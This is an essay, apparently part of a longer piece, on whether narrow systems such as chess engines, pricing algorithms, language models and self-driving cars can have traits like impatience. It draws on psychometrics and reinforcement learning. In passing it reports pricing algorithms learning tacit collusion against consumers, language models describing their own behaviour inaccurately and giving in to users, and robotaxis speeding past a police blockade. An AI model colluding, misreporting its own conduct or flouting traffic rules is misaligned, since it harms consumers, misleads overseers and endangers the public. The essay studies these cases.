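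Rajcic and Søgaard are pessimistic about this approach too. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about chess engines, because sorting points into two groups is barely a goal, and a method that fails on weights might succeed on a network's activity while it runs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as something still to work towards.

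### What a goal leaves out

*Active Inference* (2026) argues that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough for a satisfying concept of agency. They are not enough for a trait either. Suppose two chess engines both try to win, and we give each 100 positions in which a sharp attack and a quiet exchange of queens are equally good. One attacks 90 times and the other 10 times. Most chess players would call the first more aggressive.

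The Bayesian comparison cannot detect this difference if the only goal it considers is winning. When several moves are equally good, the agent description gives them equal probability, so each engine's record has the same probability, 0.5¹⁰⁰. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues has the same limitation, because it compares the engine with policies that are as random as possible given how well they perform.

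One could try to capture style with a more specific goal, by saying that the first engine wants to *win by attacking*. The adaptation test can check this by retraining the engine under rules that make attacks useless for winning. If it stops attacking, attacking was only a means to winning. If it keeps attacking and loses games as a result, "it wants to attack" becomes more plausible. But an engine that stops may still have been more aggressive than its rivals under the old rules, just as a person can be an aggressive negotiator only because it gets results.

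A system can also fail a test of agency and still have a lasting style. The frozen chess policy fails the adaptation test because playing games cannot change it. For the same reason, if it tends to attack in certain positions today, it will still do so next year.

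## How a stable trait is tested for in machines

A frozen chess policy keeps its style, but a psychologist would want more evidence before calling it aggressive. Researchers who study people or animals usually check that a behaviour is consistent over time and across situations, and that individuals differ in it. They also check that the test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the trait it is named after.

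### Mischel's challenge

People are less consistent across situations than most of us expect. In 1929 the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at meals. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, where 0 means that behaviour in one situation does not predict behaviour in another and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes how later researchers kept getting similar results. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, he concluded that researchers were wrong to expect a conscientious person to be more conscientious than other people nearly everywhere, because the evidence did not support this.

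Many psychologists took the book as an attack on the whole idea of personality. The most common reply, which Mischel associates with Seymour Epstein, was to average over many situations, since behaviour in any one of them is a noisy measurement. Suppose that any two situations correlate at 0.14, as in Newcomb's camp. The standard formula for combining measurements then gives the correlation between a boy's average over 21 situations and his average over another 21 of the same kind:

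(21 × 0.14) / (1 + 20 × 0.14) ≈ 0.77

Some boys could be reliably more outgoing than others overall, even though seeing how a boy behaved at lunch would hardly help predict how he would behave on a hike.

Mischel accepted that such averages are real and useful, but he thought they hid how a person's behaviour changes with the situation. He and Philip Peake observed college students' conscientiousness in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. It varied a lot between kinds of situation but was stable over time within each kind. Mischel gives the example of two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to those who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. If these patterns last, they are part of each person's personality.

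If a person's traits can be tied to particular kinds of situation, the same dependence in a narrow system is a weaker objection to saying that it has traits. A program that attacks when the position is level but exchanges pieces once it is ahead shows the sort of pattern Mischel had in mind.

### Measuring repeatability

Biologists measure consistency with a number called *repeatability*, the share of the variation in a behaviour that lies between individuals and not within them:

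R = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Suppose three chess engines each play three sets of ten positions in which the opponent offers a pawn as bait, and we count how many pawns they take.

| Engine | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The three averages have a variance of 9, and each engine's own scores have a variance of 1, so R = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Biologists also correct for chance differences between the averages, but this barely changes R here. If every engine had instead scored 2, 5 and 8 in some order, their averages would be the same and R would be 0.

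*Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* points out that repeatability (R) describes a group. If we compared engine A only with engines that also take about eight pawns, R would fall towards 0, even though A's play had not changed.

### Personality without a brain

Sea anemones have a diffuse net of nerves but no brain. In *High In Situ Repeatability of Behaviour Indicates Animal Personality*, Briffa and Greenaway (2011) squirted sea water at 65 of them from a syringe two centimetres away. Anemones respond by folding in their tentacles, and the researchers timed how long each took to reopen. They did this three times over about three weeks. The variance between anemones was about 30,200 seconds squared and the variance within them about 5,900, which gives a repeatability of 0.84.

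Briffa and Greenaway call this "animal personality", meaning only that individuals differ consistently from one another. Biologists often count quick recovery from a fright as *boldness*. *Boldness is not associated with dynamic performance capacity in hermit crabs* defines boldness as an individual's reaction to any risky situation, which does not require the animal to feel brave. The same paper warns that such words can suggest causes when the evidence shows only that the behaviour is repeatable. For instance, an anemone might open early because it is hungry, and "bold" would then be a misleading name for what the syringe test measured.

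An anemone's surroundings might also explain its behaviour. The anemones in the study stayed in place, so one might always have faced stronger waves than another. Briffa and Greenaway could check only water temperature, and only at one of their two sites. Repeatability at that site was 0.90 after they corrected for temperature and 0.62 without the correction.

Most animals score much lower. The zebra finch paper cites two surveys of earlier studies, which found average repeatabilities of 0.4 and 0.48. *Active crocodiles are less sociable* followed 118 crocodiles over ten years and found repeatabilities of 0.37 for daily activity and 0.13 for sociability. Repeatability also depends on the time between tests. *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management* reports repeatabilities for exploration of 0.56 and 0.80 over short intervals, but 0.36 and 0.48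 over longer ones.

A high repeatability means little unless we know how much the situations varied. People are no more consistent than most animals by this measure. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), the psychologist William Fleeson typically found that only 20% to 40% of the variation in how people expressed the main personality traits was between people. The rest came from the same person acting differently at different times. But this is poor evidence that an anemone has more personality than a person, because the anemone got the same squirt of water in the same pool each time, while Fleeson's participants were going about their lives.

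### What changes for a machine

A frozen deterministic program always responds the same way to the same situation, so its variance in that situation is 0, and repeatability is 1 if any two programs differ. If one chess program always opens with its king's pawn and another with its queen's pawn, the test would show a perfectly stable difference, but nobody would call it a difference in character. Repeating the test a year later would give the same result and so provide no new evidence.

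A useful test therefore has to vary the situation. *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, a review of biologists' terms, distinguishes a *situation*, a set of environmental conditions, from a *context*, a kind of activity such as feeding or caring for young. Testers can easily vary a chess program's situations by changing the opening, the opponent or the time on the clock, but its context is always chess, so any trait they find is a trait "at chess". The situations also need to differ substantially, since a hundred positions from the same opening may provide little more evidence than one.

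Machines are in some ways easier to test than people. Mischel's team needed a summer camp, video cameras and trained observers to watch children in comparable situations for weeks. A programmer can give every engine the same ten thousand positions and reset it after each one.

None of this shows that the test measures the right trait. Psychologists usually check construct validity in three ways, which we can illustrate with the bait test as a measure of impatience:

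- *Convergent validity*: the score should agree with other measures of the same trait. Engines that take the bait should also tend to attack before their pieces are ready.
- *Discriminant validity*: the score should not just reflect something else. If the engines that take the bait are simply the weak ones, the test measures weakness.
- *Criterion validity*: the score should predict things outside the test, such as how the engine plays in tournaments.

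A behaviour can be repeatable and still predict little outside the test. *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* measured shyness, activity and exploration in wild crickets brought into a laboratory. All three were repeatable (0.25 to 0.32), but they predicted only some aspects of the crickets' behaviour in the wild.

### Which machine is the individual

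Repeatability compares individuals, and it is not obvious what counts as an individual when the subject is a chess program. A thousand copies of one program will all play the same way, so there is no variation between them to measure. Training runs are a more promising candidate, because runs with the same reward can produce different policies even if they differ only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training.

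Cloned animals offer a fairly close comparison. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, put 26 genetically identical fish into identical tanks immediately after birth and photographed them every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. Despite having the same genes and the same kind of tank, the fish already differed consistently on their first day, with a repeatability of 0.65 for swimming speed. These differences grew over time, and the differences on the first day predicted how the fish behaved ten weeks later.

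Training the same network more than once can produce different results. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* found significant differences in the internal workings of networks that differed only in their random seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) found differences in behaviour too, after training a model three times with each of two rewards. For one reward, a measure of the resulting behaviour was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so even its sign depended on the run. The results varied more between runs than between rewards. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, had already recommended reporting the performance of trained game-playing agents as a distribution instead of a single number. Training one aggressive engine is therefore not enough to show that its reward makes engines aggressive.

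Separate training runs do not always produce different behavior. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies to play Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. Every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. When the researchers used a method that pushes policies to differ, some moved into shallower water, and in four of five trials the best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored all the independent ones. Calling the independently trained policies cautious for staying so deep would not distinguish them from one another.

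With language models, there are even more candidates for what has the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes the model from a piece of hardware running it and from the model as it runs in one conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which lasts through a whole conversation even if the company switches models partway. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites a list of six candidates, including a lineage of models and a character that a model presents.

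These proposals are mostly about where a mind would be, if there is one. For testing traits, the choice of what to count as an individual can depend on what someone wants to predict. A player deciding which engine to practise against should compare finished engines, while an engineer studying the effects of a reward should compare training runs. Treating each game as an individual would make little sense, because a tendency that ended with the game would not be a trait.

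### Questionnaires for language models

Unlike chess engines, language models can fill in personality questionnaires. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two tests of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

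Each model took two personality tests, one with 300 statements, such as "I value cooperation over competition", and one with 44. It was told to answer as someone who fitted a short description, such as a person who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. Combining 50 descriptions with five ways of introducing the statements and five ways of presenting the answers gave 1,250 profiles per model. If the tests worked, profiles that scored as extraverted on one should also score as extraverted on the other.

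Models that had only learned to continue text failed. Llama 2 70B's scores on the two tests had an average correlation of 0.00. The version trained further as a chatbot reached 0.82, and the best models reached 0.90. The larger chatbots also did well on other checks, such as whether higher agreeableness scores went with lower scores on an aggression questionnaire, as they do in people.

The results of Serapio-García and colleagues are good evidence that large chatbots can answer questionnaires coherently *in character*. They are weaker evidence that the models have personalities of their own, because much of the variation came from the 50 persona descriptions. The models' scores on other questionnaires also do not show how they behave. Telling a model to have a certain personality did change the social media posts it wrote, but writing in a requested style is close to what chatbots are trained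 to do.

A model's scores may also not mean the same thing as a person's. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must first establish *measurement invariance*, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in people and models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models' answers often do not group together as people's do, but adds that the method may be at fault, so this does not necessarily mean that models lack the traits.

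### What models say and what they do

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared the questionnaire answers of 12 chatbots with their behaviour. In one task, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that some would earn points and others would lose them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree, to test whether it would give in. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as far more agreeable but had little consistent effect on how often it gave in.

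The Big Five may have been the wrong thing to test, since such broad traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with specific behaviour even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked 11 models about the particular task. For example, a model rated how far it intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The Big Five answers did not predict behaviour, but when the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific answers predicted it with an average correlation of 0.40 on three of the four tasks, about as well as people's stated intentions predict their behaviour.

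A model that could still see its answers might just have acted consistently with them, so the researchers also put the questions and the task in separate conversations. They checked whether the behaviour stayed the same between the two set-ups.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
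| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Bias in associating social groups with words | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Bias comes closest to a trait by this measure, since the behaviour hardly changed. But models whose stated intention was to be less biased tended to be more biased, so relying on those statements would have been worse than ignoring them. Whether models gave in to users depended so much on the conversation that the researchers found no stable tendency.

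In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether models describe themselves accurately when the questions are about things chatbots do. The 300 items covered habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The 25 models answered each item 30 times, and their answers were very consistent. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and these ratings was 0.09. Raters saw clear differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' own answers about guardedness did not track those differences (−0.14). The correlation was higher for verbosity (0.40), though that figure is uncertain with only 25 models.

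In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested models for impulsiveness, a trait close to impatience. They turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 dilemmas and asked 25 models for advice. In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking, although everyone surveyed advised waiting. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in dilemmas on which people disagreed, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

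People were also fairly evenly split on those dilemmas, so that result is less damning than it sounds. It is also debatable whether telling someone else to book a holiday shows that a model is itself impulsive, which is a question of construct validity. Even when people were evenly divided, a model repeated the same advice over 90% of the time on average. But models from different companies also mostly agreed with one another, so there was less difference between individual models for a trait word to describe.

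### Judging by behaviour alone

A chess engine cannot say whether it considers itself cautious, so we have to judge it by how it plays. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence about personality: what people say about themselves, how others rate them, and what they do in structured situations. The last two are also available for an engine.

Doing without self-descriptions would hardly be a loss with language models, but it is a more serious one with people. *Your LLM, Your Style* cites research in which self-descriptions and behavioural tests of the same trait correlated at only about 0 to 0.20, though it also notes that people's Big Five answers predict divorce, success at work and even how long they live. A likely reason is that people have seen themselves in thousands of situations, which their answers summarise, while a laboratory test might last ten minutes.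 Testers can make up for the lack of self-descriptions from a chess engine by running it through thousands of positions.

Ana can also explain her moves. If she rushed them because she had a train to catch, we would stop calling her impatient. A tester has to find out by experiment why an engine takes the pawn, for instance by letting it search further ahead and seeing whether it still does. No such experiment would show whether the engine is irritated. A statement from the engine, if it could make one, would not settle the matter either, because language models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior poorly.

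## Whether a narrow system can be impatient

Suppose Ana is waiting in her car to turn onto a busy road. We might mean three things by calling her impatient. She may generally prefer a small benefit soon to a larger one later, which economists call *discounting*. She may refuse a five-second gap in the traffic at first and then squeeze into a four-second gap after two minutes, which shows a *growing readiness* to act as the wait continues. Or she may just be irritated.

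In people, irritation, discounting and growing readiness to act often go together, which may be why one word covers all three. *Simulating the effect of different lighting conditions on left-turn driving behavior* describes a driving-simulator experiment with 32 people, in which drivers whom the researchers had made angry turned left through gaps averaging 5.06 seconds, compared with 5.97 seconds for the others. A machine could easily have one of the three traits without the others. Nobody has evidence that a chess engine or a self-driving car feels irritated, so people who think impatience requires feeling won't call these systems impatient. Discounting and growing readiness are easier to check, but each needs its own test.

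### Valuing later rewards less

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward loses value by being multiplied by δ once for every step of delay. If the rewards are r₀ now, r₁ after one step and so on, training aims for a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …

Suppose a system can take 1 point now or 2 points in five steps. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, the 2 points are worth 2 × 0.95⁵, or about 1.55, so the system waits. With a δ of 0.8, they are worth 2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.66, so it takes the single point. The system is indifferent when 2δ⁵ = 1, or when δ is about 0.87.

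With a discount factor of 0.8, the system gives up the larger reward because of the delay. If the 2 points were only three steps away, they would be worth 1.02 and the system would wait for them. "Impatient" therefore fits this system better than it fits the chess program, which is short-sighted because its search stops before it reaches the later gain. The contrast disappears at a discount factor of 0, where later rewards count for nothing and "short-sighted" fits the system just as well.

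A system can also hurry without discounting. Suppose δ is 1, but the designer deducts 0.3 points for every step the system spends waiting. The 2 points are then worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the system again takes the single point. A tester can tell the two cases apart by multiplying both rewards by ten. The discounting system still takes the smaller reward, since 20 points in five steps are worth only 6.6, less than the 10 it can have now. The system that loses points for waiting now waits, because 20 − 1.5 is 18.5. Some people we call impatient undervalue the future, and others hate waiting. Someone who wants to predict what a machine will do when the rewards grow needs to know which pattern it has.

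### Why discounting does not make a system less patient over time

A constant discount factor, even a low one, does not make a system more impatient the longer it waits. For example, a system that has started waiting for its 2 points does not become more inclined to stop and take 1 point instead, though it can do so at every step.

| Steps left | Value of the 2 points at δ = 0.95 | Value at δ = 0.8 | Choice at δ = 0.8 |
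|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.66 | Take 1 point |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.82 | Take 1 point |
| 3 | 1.71 | 1.02 | Wait |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.28 | Wait |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.60 | Wait |

If anything, the system becomes *more* likely to keep waiting, because the reward is getting closer. Its calculation does not include the steps it has already waited.

Drivers stuck in traffic don't know when the wait will end. To model this, suppose the 2 points arrive at random, with a one in five chance at each step, and the system can settle for 1 point at any time. At a discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worth about 1.58 points, which is more than 1, so the system waits. If the 2 points still haven't arrived after fifty steps, waiting is worth the same as before, because the chance at the next step is still one in five.

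The system would give up if those fifty unlucky steps led it to lower its estimate of the chance from one in five to one in fifty. Waiting would then be worth only 0.55, so it would take the single point. An onlooker who saw it hold out for a long time and then settle for less would probably say that it had lost patience. But only its estimate of the chance would have changed, not the weight it gives to later rewards. The same may be true of a driver who gives up after slowly realising that the road is always this busy.

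### Patient pricing algorithms

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, varied the discount factor of a narrow system and measured the effect. Two algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. In each period, each algorithm chose one of 15 prices, with only the two prices from the previous period as input, and received its profit as a reward. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates, here the long-run profit from each price in each situation. They first chose prices at random, then gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate. A session normally ended when neither algorithm's best price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of settings.

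Patience matters in such a market because undercutting a rival pays at once and costs later. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period while both keep prices high. A firm that undercuts earns 16 once and then, because its rival retaliates, 6 per period for ever. At a discount factor of 0.95, keeping prices high is worth 200 and undercutting is worth 130. At 0.35, keeping prices high is worth about 15.4 and undercutting about 19.2. In this example it pays to undercut whenever the discount factor is below 0.6. (The algorithms' actual punishments were shorter, and prices gradually recovered.)

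Calvano and colleagues measured success by the *profit gain*:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means the algorithms compete fully, and 100% means they earn as much as a monopolist would. At a discount factor of 0.95, the gain was over 80%, although nobody had told the algorithms to cooperate and they could not communicate. The gain fell smoothly as the discount factor fell, reaching 16% at 0.35. Even this small gain may be partly an artefact, since the competitive price was not one of the 15 prices the algorithms could choose, and rounding it up would by itself give a gain of about 12%.

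So far, "patient" and "impatient" work well as descriptions. Someone who knew only that an algorithm was patient could predict that it would keep its price high rather than undercut its rival, even though that behavior looks nothing like waiting for a reward.

Below 0.35, however, the profit gain rose again. The rise was small, but it went against the theory, which predicts that less patient firms collude less. Calvano and colleagues think the discount factor was also changing how fast the algorithms learned. After each period, an algorithm updates one estimate in its table as follows:

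new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate. In the last bracket, only the profit is new, since the estimate for the next situation was already in the table. Lowering δ shrinks the contribution of that stored estimate and gives the latest profit relatively more influence. The algorithm then effectively updates faster, which can disrupt learning while both algorithms are still trying prices at random. If this is right, the discount factor does not measure patience alone, and calling an algorithm "very impatient" would lead people to expect slightly lower prices than it charges.

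High prices alone do not show patience either. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak. In it, algorithms with no memory and no regard for the future restricted output, and so raised prices, even more than far-sighted ones did. The short-sighted algorithms could not have been deterring each other with the threat of punishment, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy. To distinguish patience from incompetence, researchers have to check whether an algorithm punishes a rival that cuts its price and whether its own policy is close to the best available reply. The algorithms with a discount factor of 0.95 did well on both checks.

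Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, added booms and slumps. Two Q-learning algorithms sold identical products, and each was told whether current demand was high or low before it set a price. Undercutting brings a larger immediate gain in a boom because there are more customers to take. Ye varied the discount factor from 0.60 to 0.99 and calls the algorithms near the top of that range "sufficiently patient".

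The patient algorithms most often charged the same price in booms and slumps. At a discount factor of 0.96, they did so in 49% of sessions, at an average price of 2.66. The competitive price was 0, and the monopoly price was 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom. Between about 0.70 and 0.85, the algorithms most often charged less in booms, which removed most of the incentive to undercut. Below that range, constant prices were again the most common pattern, but at about 0.5, close to the competitive level.

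Very patient and rather impatient algorithms could therefore both keep prices constant, and an observer would have to look at the price level to tell them apart. Economic theory predicts lower prices in booms only when the discount factor is below 0.583, but algorithms of intermediate patience showed this pattern at discount factors well above that. An observer who used the theory to infer their patience from their prices would have underestimated it.

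### The same discount factor in people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learning algorithms with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Two defectors got 25 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 and left the other with 12. Two cooperators each got 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which made twelve versions of the game. The researchers took the human results for eight versions from earlier studies and recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam for the other four.

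With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The largest difference was at a discount factor of 0.75 with 40 points for mutual cooperation, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%.

The algorithms and the people had the same discount factor, so the algorithms' lower rate of cooperation does not show that they were less patient. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that learning explains much of the difference. People arrive with a lifetime of practice at cooperating and can guess what a partner intends, while the algorithms start with neither advantage. With much more exploration during training, the algorithms cooperated more than people in the two versions with the highest discount factor and the larger rewards, by 2 to 4 percentage points. In most of the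 other versions, the extra exploration did not help, and people still cooperated more.

It is also hard to say that people and algorithms had the same discount factor, because an experimenter cannot set a person's. Instead, experimenters give the game a fixed chance of ending after each round, and a 5% chance stands in for a discount factor of 0.95. This is mathematically equivalent to discounting for a player who does not mind risk, since a reward that is 5% less likely to arrive is worth 5% less.

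But they describe different characters. A man who takes the money now because the game may end at any moment is not impatient. He may be happy to wait for a payment he is sure to get. A company might set its algorithm's discount factor at 0.95 because it cares less about next year's profits, or because it thinks the product may be withdrawn. The algorithm would learn the same policy either way, so only the first company has a reason to call it impatient, and that reason lies in the company's plans. This is a weakness in identifying impatience with a low discount factor. The plainer claim, that the algorithm acts as if later rewards were worth less, is true in both cases.

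### Growing readier to go

Traffic engineers study *gap acceptance*, which is how drivers decide when to pull out. A gap is the time between one passing car and the next, and a driver's *critical gap* is the shortest one the driver will accept. Engineers can't observe a critical gap directly, so they infer it from the gaps that drivers accept and reject.

TU Delft's *Gap acceptance theory and models* applies a common model to overtaking. In this model, each driver has a critical gap that stays constant in a given situation, however long the driver has waited. The textbook notes that this leaves out impatience. *Congestion analysis of unsignalized intersections* (2018) includes it by giving a driver a separate critical gap for each attempt. For instance, a driver who requires 6 seconds on the first attempt, 5.5 on the second and 5 on the third would refuse a 5.2-second gap at first but accept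 one on the third attempt. This definition doesn't require the driver to feel anything, so a self-driving car could fully meet it.

There is fairly good evidence that human drivers meet it. *Evaluation of the Waiting-Time effect on Critical Gaps at Roundabouts* (Polus, Shiftan and Shmueli-Lazar, 2005) found that waiting time had a significant effect on the critical gap, contrary to the usual assumption that a driver's behaviour does not change during the wait. *Investigating Mixed Logit Analysis of Critical Headways at a Single-Lane Instrumented Roundabout* (Hainen) studied 29,403 vehicles that had each refused at least two gaps, and its results also suggest that drivers change their critical gap as they wait.

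*A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) found the opposite in people crossing a road on foot. Pedestrians who had waited 10 seconds were about 42% more likely to accept a three-second gap than those who had waited 30 seconds. The paper attributes this to cautious people waiting longer and people in a hurry crossing early.

A crowd can seem to grow more patient even if nobody in it changes. Suppose 50 hasty pedestrians each have an 80% chance of accepting a three-second gap, and 50 cautious ones each have a 20% chance. At the first such gap, 40 hasty and 10 cautious people cross on average, which is half the crowd. That leaves 10 hasty people and 40 cautious ones. At the next gap, 8 of each cross, which is only 32% of those still waiting. The share falls because most of the hasty people crossed at the first gap.

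This effect makes growing readiness harder to detect, so the studies that found it in drivers are more convincing. Hainen's method also accounts for differences between drivers. But even a driver who accepts smaller gaps after a long wait may do so because they have learned that long gaps are rare on that road, like the system that lowered its estimate to one in fifty.

A programmer could easily give a car the same habit by reducing the required gap by a hundredth of a second for every second of waiting. A car that learned by imitating human drivers might pick up the habit from their examples without anyone intending it. A car could also learn it by trial and error if its designers included the time waited among its inputs and increased the penalty as the wait grew longer.

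Impatience would be easier to test for in a self-driving car than in a person. A tester could bring the car to the same simulated junction a thousand times, offer gaps of different lengths in random order, and check whether it accepts shorter gaps the longer it waits. Every run would use the same software, so the result could not be skewed by hasty drivers going first and leaving only cautious ones waiting. The car might also accept shorter gaps because it had learned during the wait how busy the road was. To rule this out, the tester could give it that information in advance, if its software could use it.

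### Hurry and assertiveness in self-driving cars

Public complaints about self-driving cars are mostly about how boldly they drive in general, not whether they get bolder as they wait.

Tesla lets its customers choose how its driver-assistance software drives. An earlier version had profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, and according to InsideEVs, the last two allowed the car to roll through stop signs, which is illegal. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual, lists five newer profiles. In Sloth, the default, the car drives under the speed limit. In Chill it stays in slower lanes and rarely changes lane, and in Standard it keeps up with the traffic. In Hurry it drives faster and changes lane more often, and in Mad Max it does both even more. The owner can switch between profiles by rolling a button on the steering wheel.

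These names are useful because they cover more than one habit. Someone who sees a Tesla in Mad Max speeding can also expect it to change lanes often. But none of the descriptions mentions how long the car has been waiting, so they do not show growing readiness. They do not show discounting either, since a fixed penalty for every minute on the road would also make a car hurry. The manual therefore supports little more than describing the car as "in a hurry".

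The names are also unreliable guides to what the car will do. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the profiles change between software updates, sometimes by a lot. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, while others found Mad Max driving below the speed limit. Many wanted to set a top speed themselves, and a number in miles per hour would have been more informative to them than the name "Mad Max". Earlier versions had allowed this, but Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had no plans to bring it back.

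Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, makes the choice for its whole fleet. Its product director, Chris Ludwick, says in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt the traffic around them. A pedestrian in San Francisco guessed correctly that someone had changed the programming when a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) adds reports of abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

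The crash records give a different impression. Understanding AI's article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always by being too cautious, such as stopping in a freeway lane because its software did not allow it to continue.

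Both accounts can be right. The pedestrian was comparing Waymos with the more timid Waymos of the year before, and the cars may well have become more assertive since then but still be no more assertive than human drivers. Serious crashes are also a poor sample of everyday driving, since a car can cut in often without hitting anyone. But the crash records are evidence against calling Waymos aggressive drivers without saying compared with whom.

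Another incident looked much more like impatience. In November 2026, two police cars in California were weaving across a freeway to slow traffic for workers on the road ahead. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* reports that a Waymo tried to pass them in the left lane until they moved to block it. A human driver who did this would seem extremely impatient. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, thinks the software could not interpret an unfamiliar situation. If he is right, the car was not impatient with the road block, because it had not recognised it. A tester could check this by presenting the same software with a delay it does recognise, such as a red light. If the car waits there without trouble, a failure to recognise the road block is the better explanation.

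Regulators have mostly asked about violations rather than character. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes. According to ABC7 News' *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes*, that covers essentially every Tesla with the self-driving software, regardless of the driving profile selected. Later that month, the agency also asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max mode. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the agency as holding the person behind the wheel "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. A year later, the agency was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 robotaxis speeds in school zones, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs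 probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

Regulators have also scrutinized Waymo. NHTSA began investigating the company in 2025 after 19 reports of its cars passing parked school buses. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, citing the police road block and poor driving around closed lanes and construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update.

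### Traits or settings

One could argue that none of this is impatience, because impatience in a person is a trait, whereas Mad Max is a setting that somebody else chose. The same argument could be made about a discount factor, which somebody else also chooses.

The fact that someone else chose a system's disposition is not a good reason to deny that the system is impatient. People don't choose their own temperaments from scratch either, and breeders have deliberately produced docile dogs for centuries, yet people still call those dogs docile. If a car reliably hurried in many kinds of traffic for ten years, it would be odd to refuse to call it impatient because an engineer had intended it to hurry.

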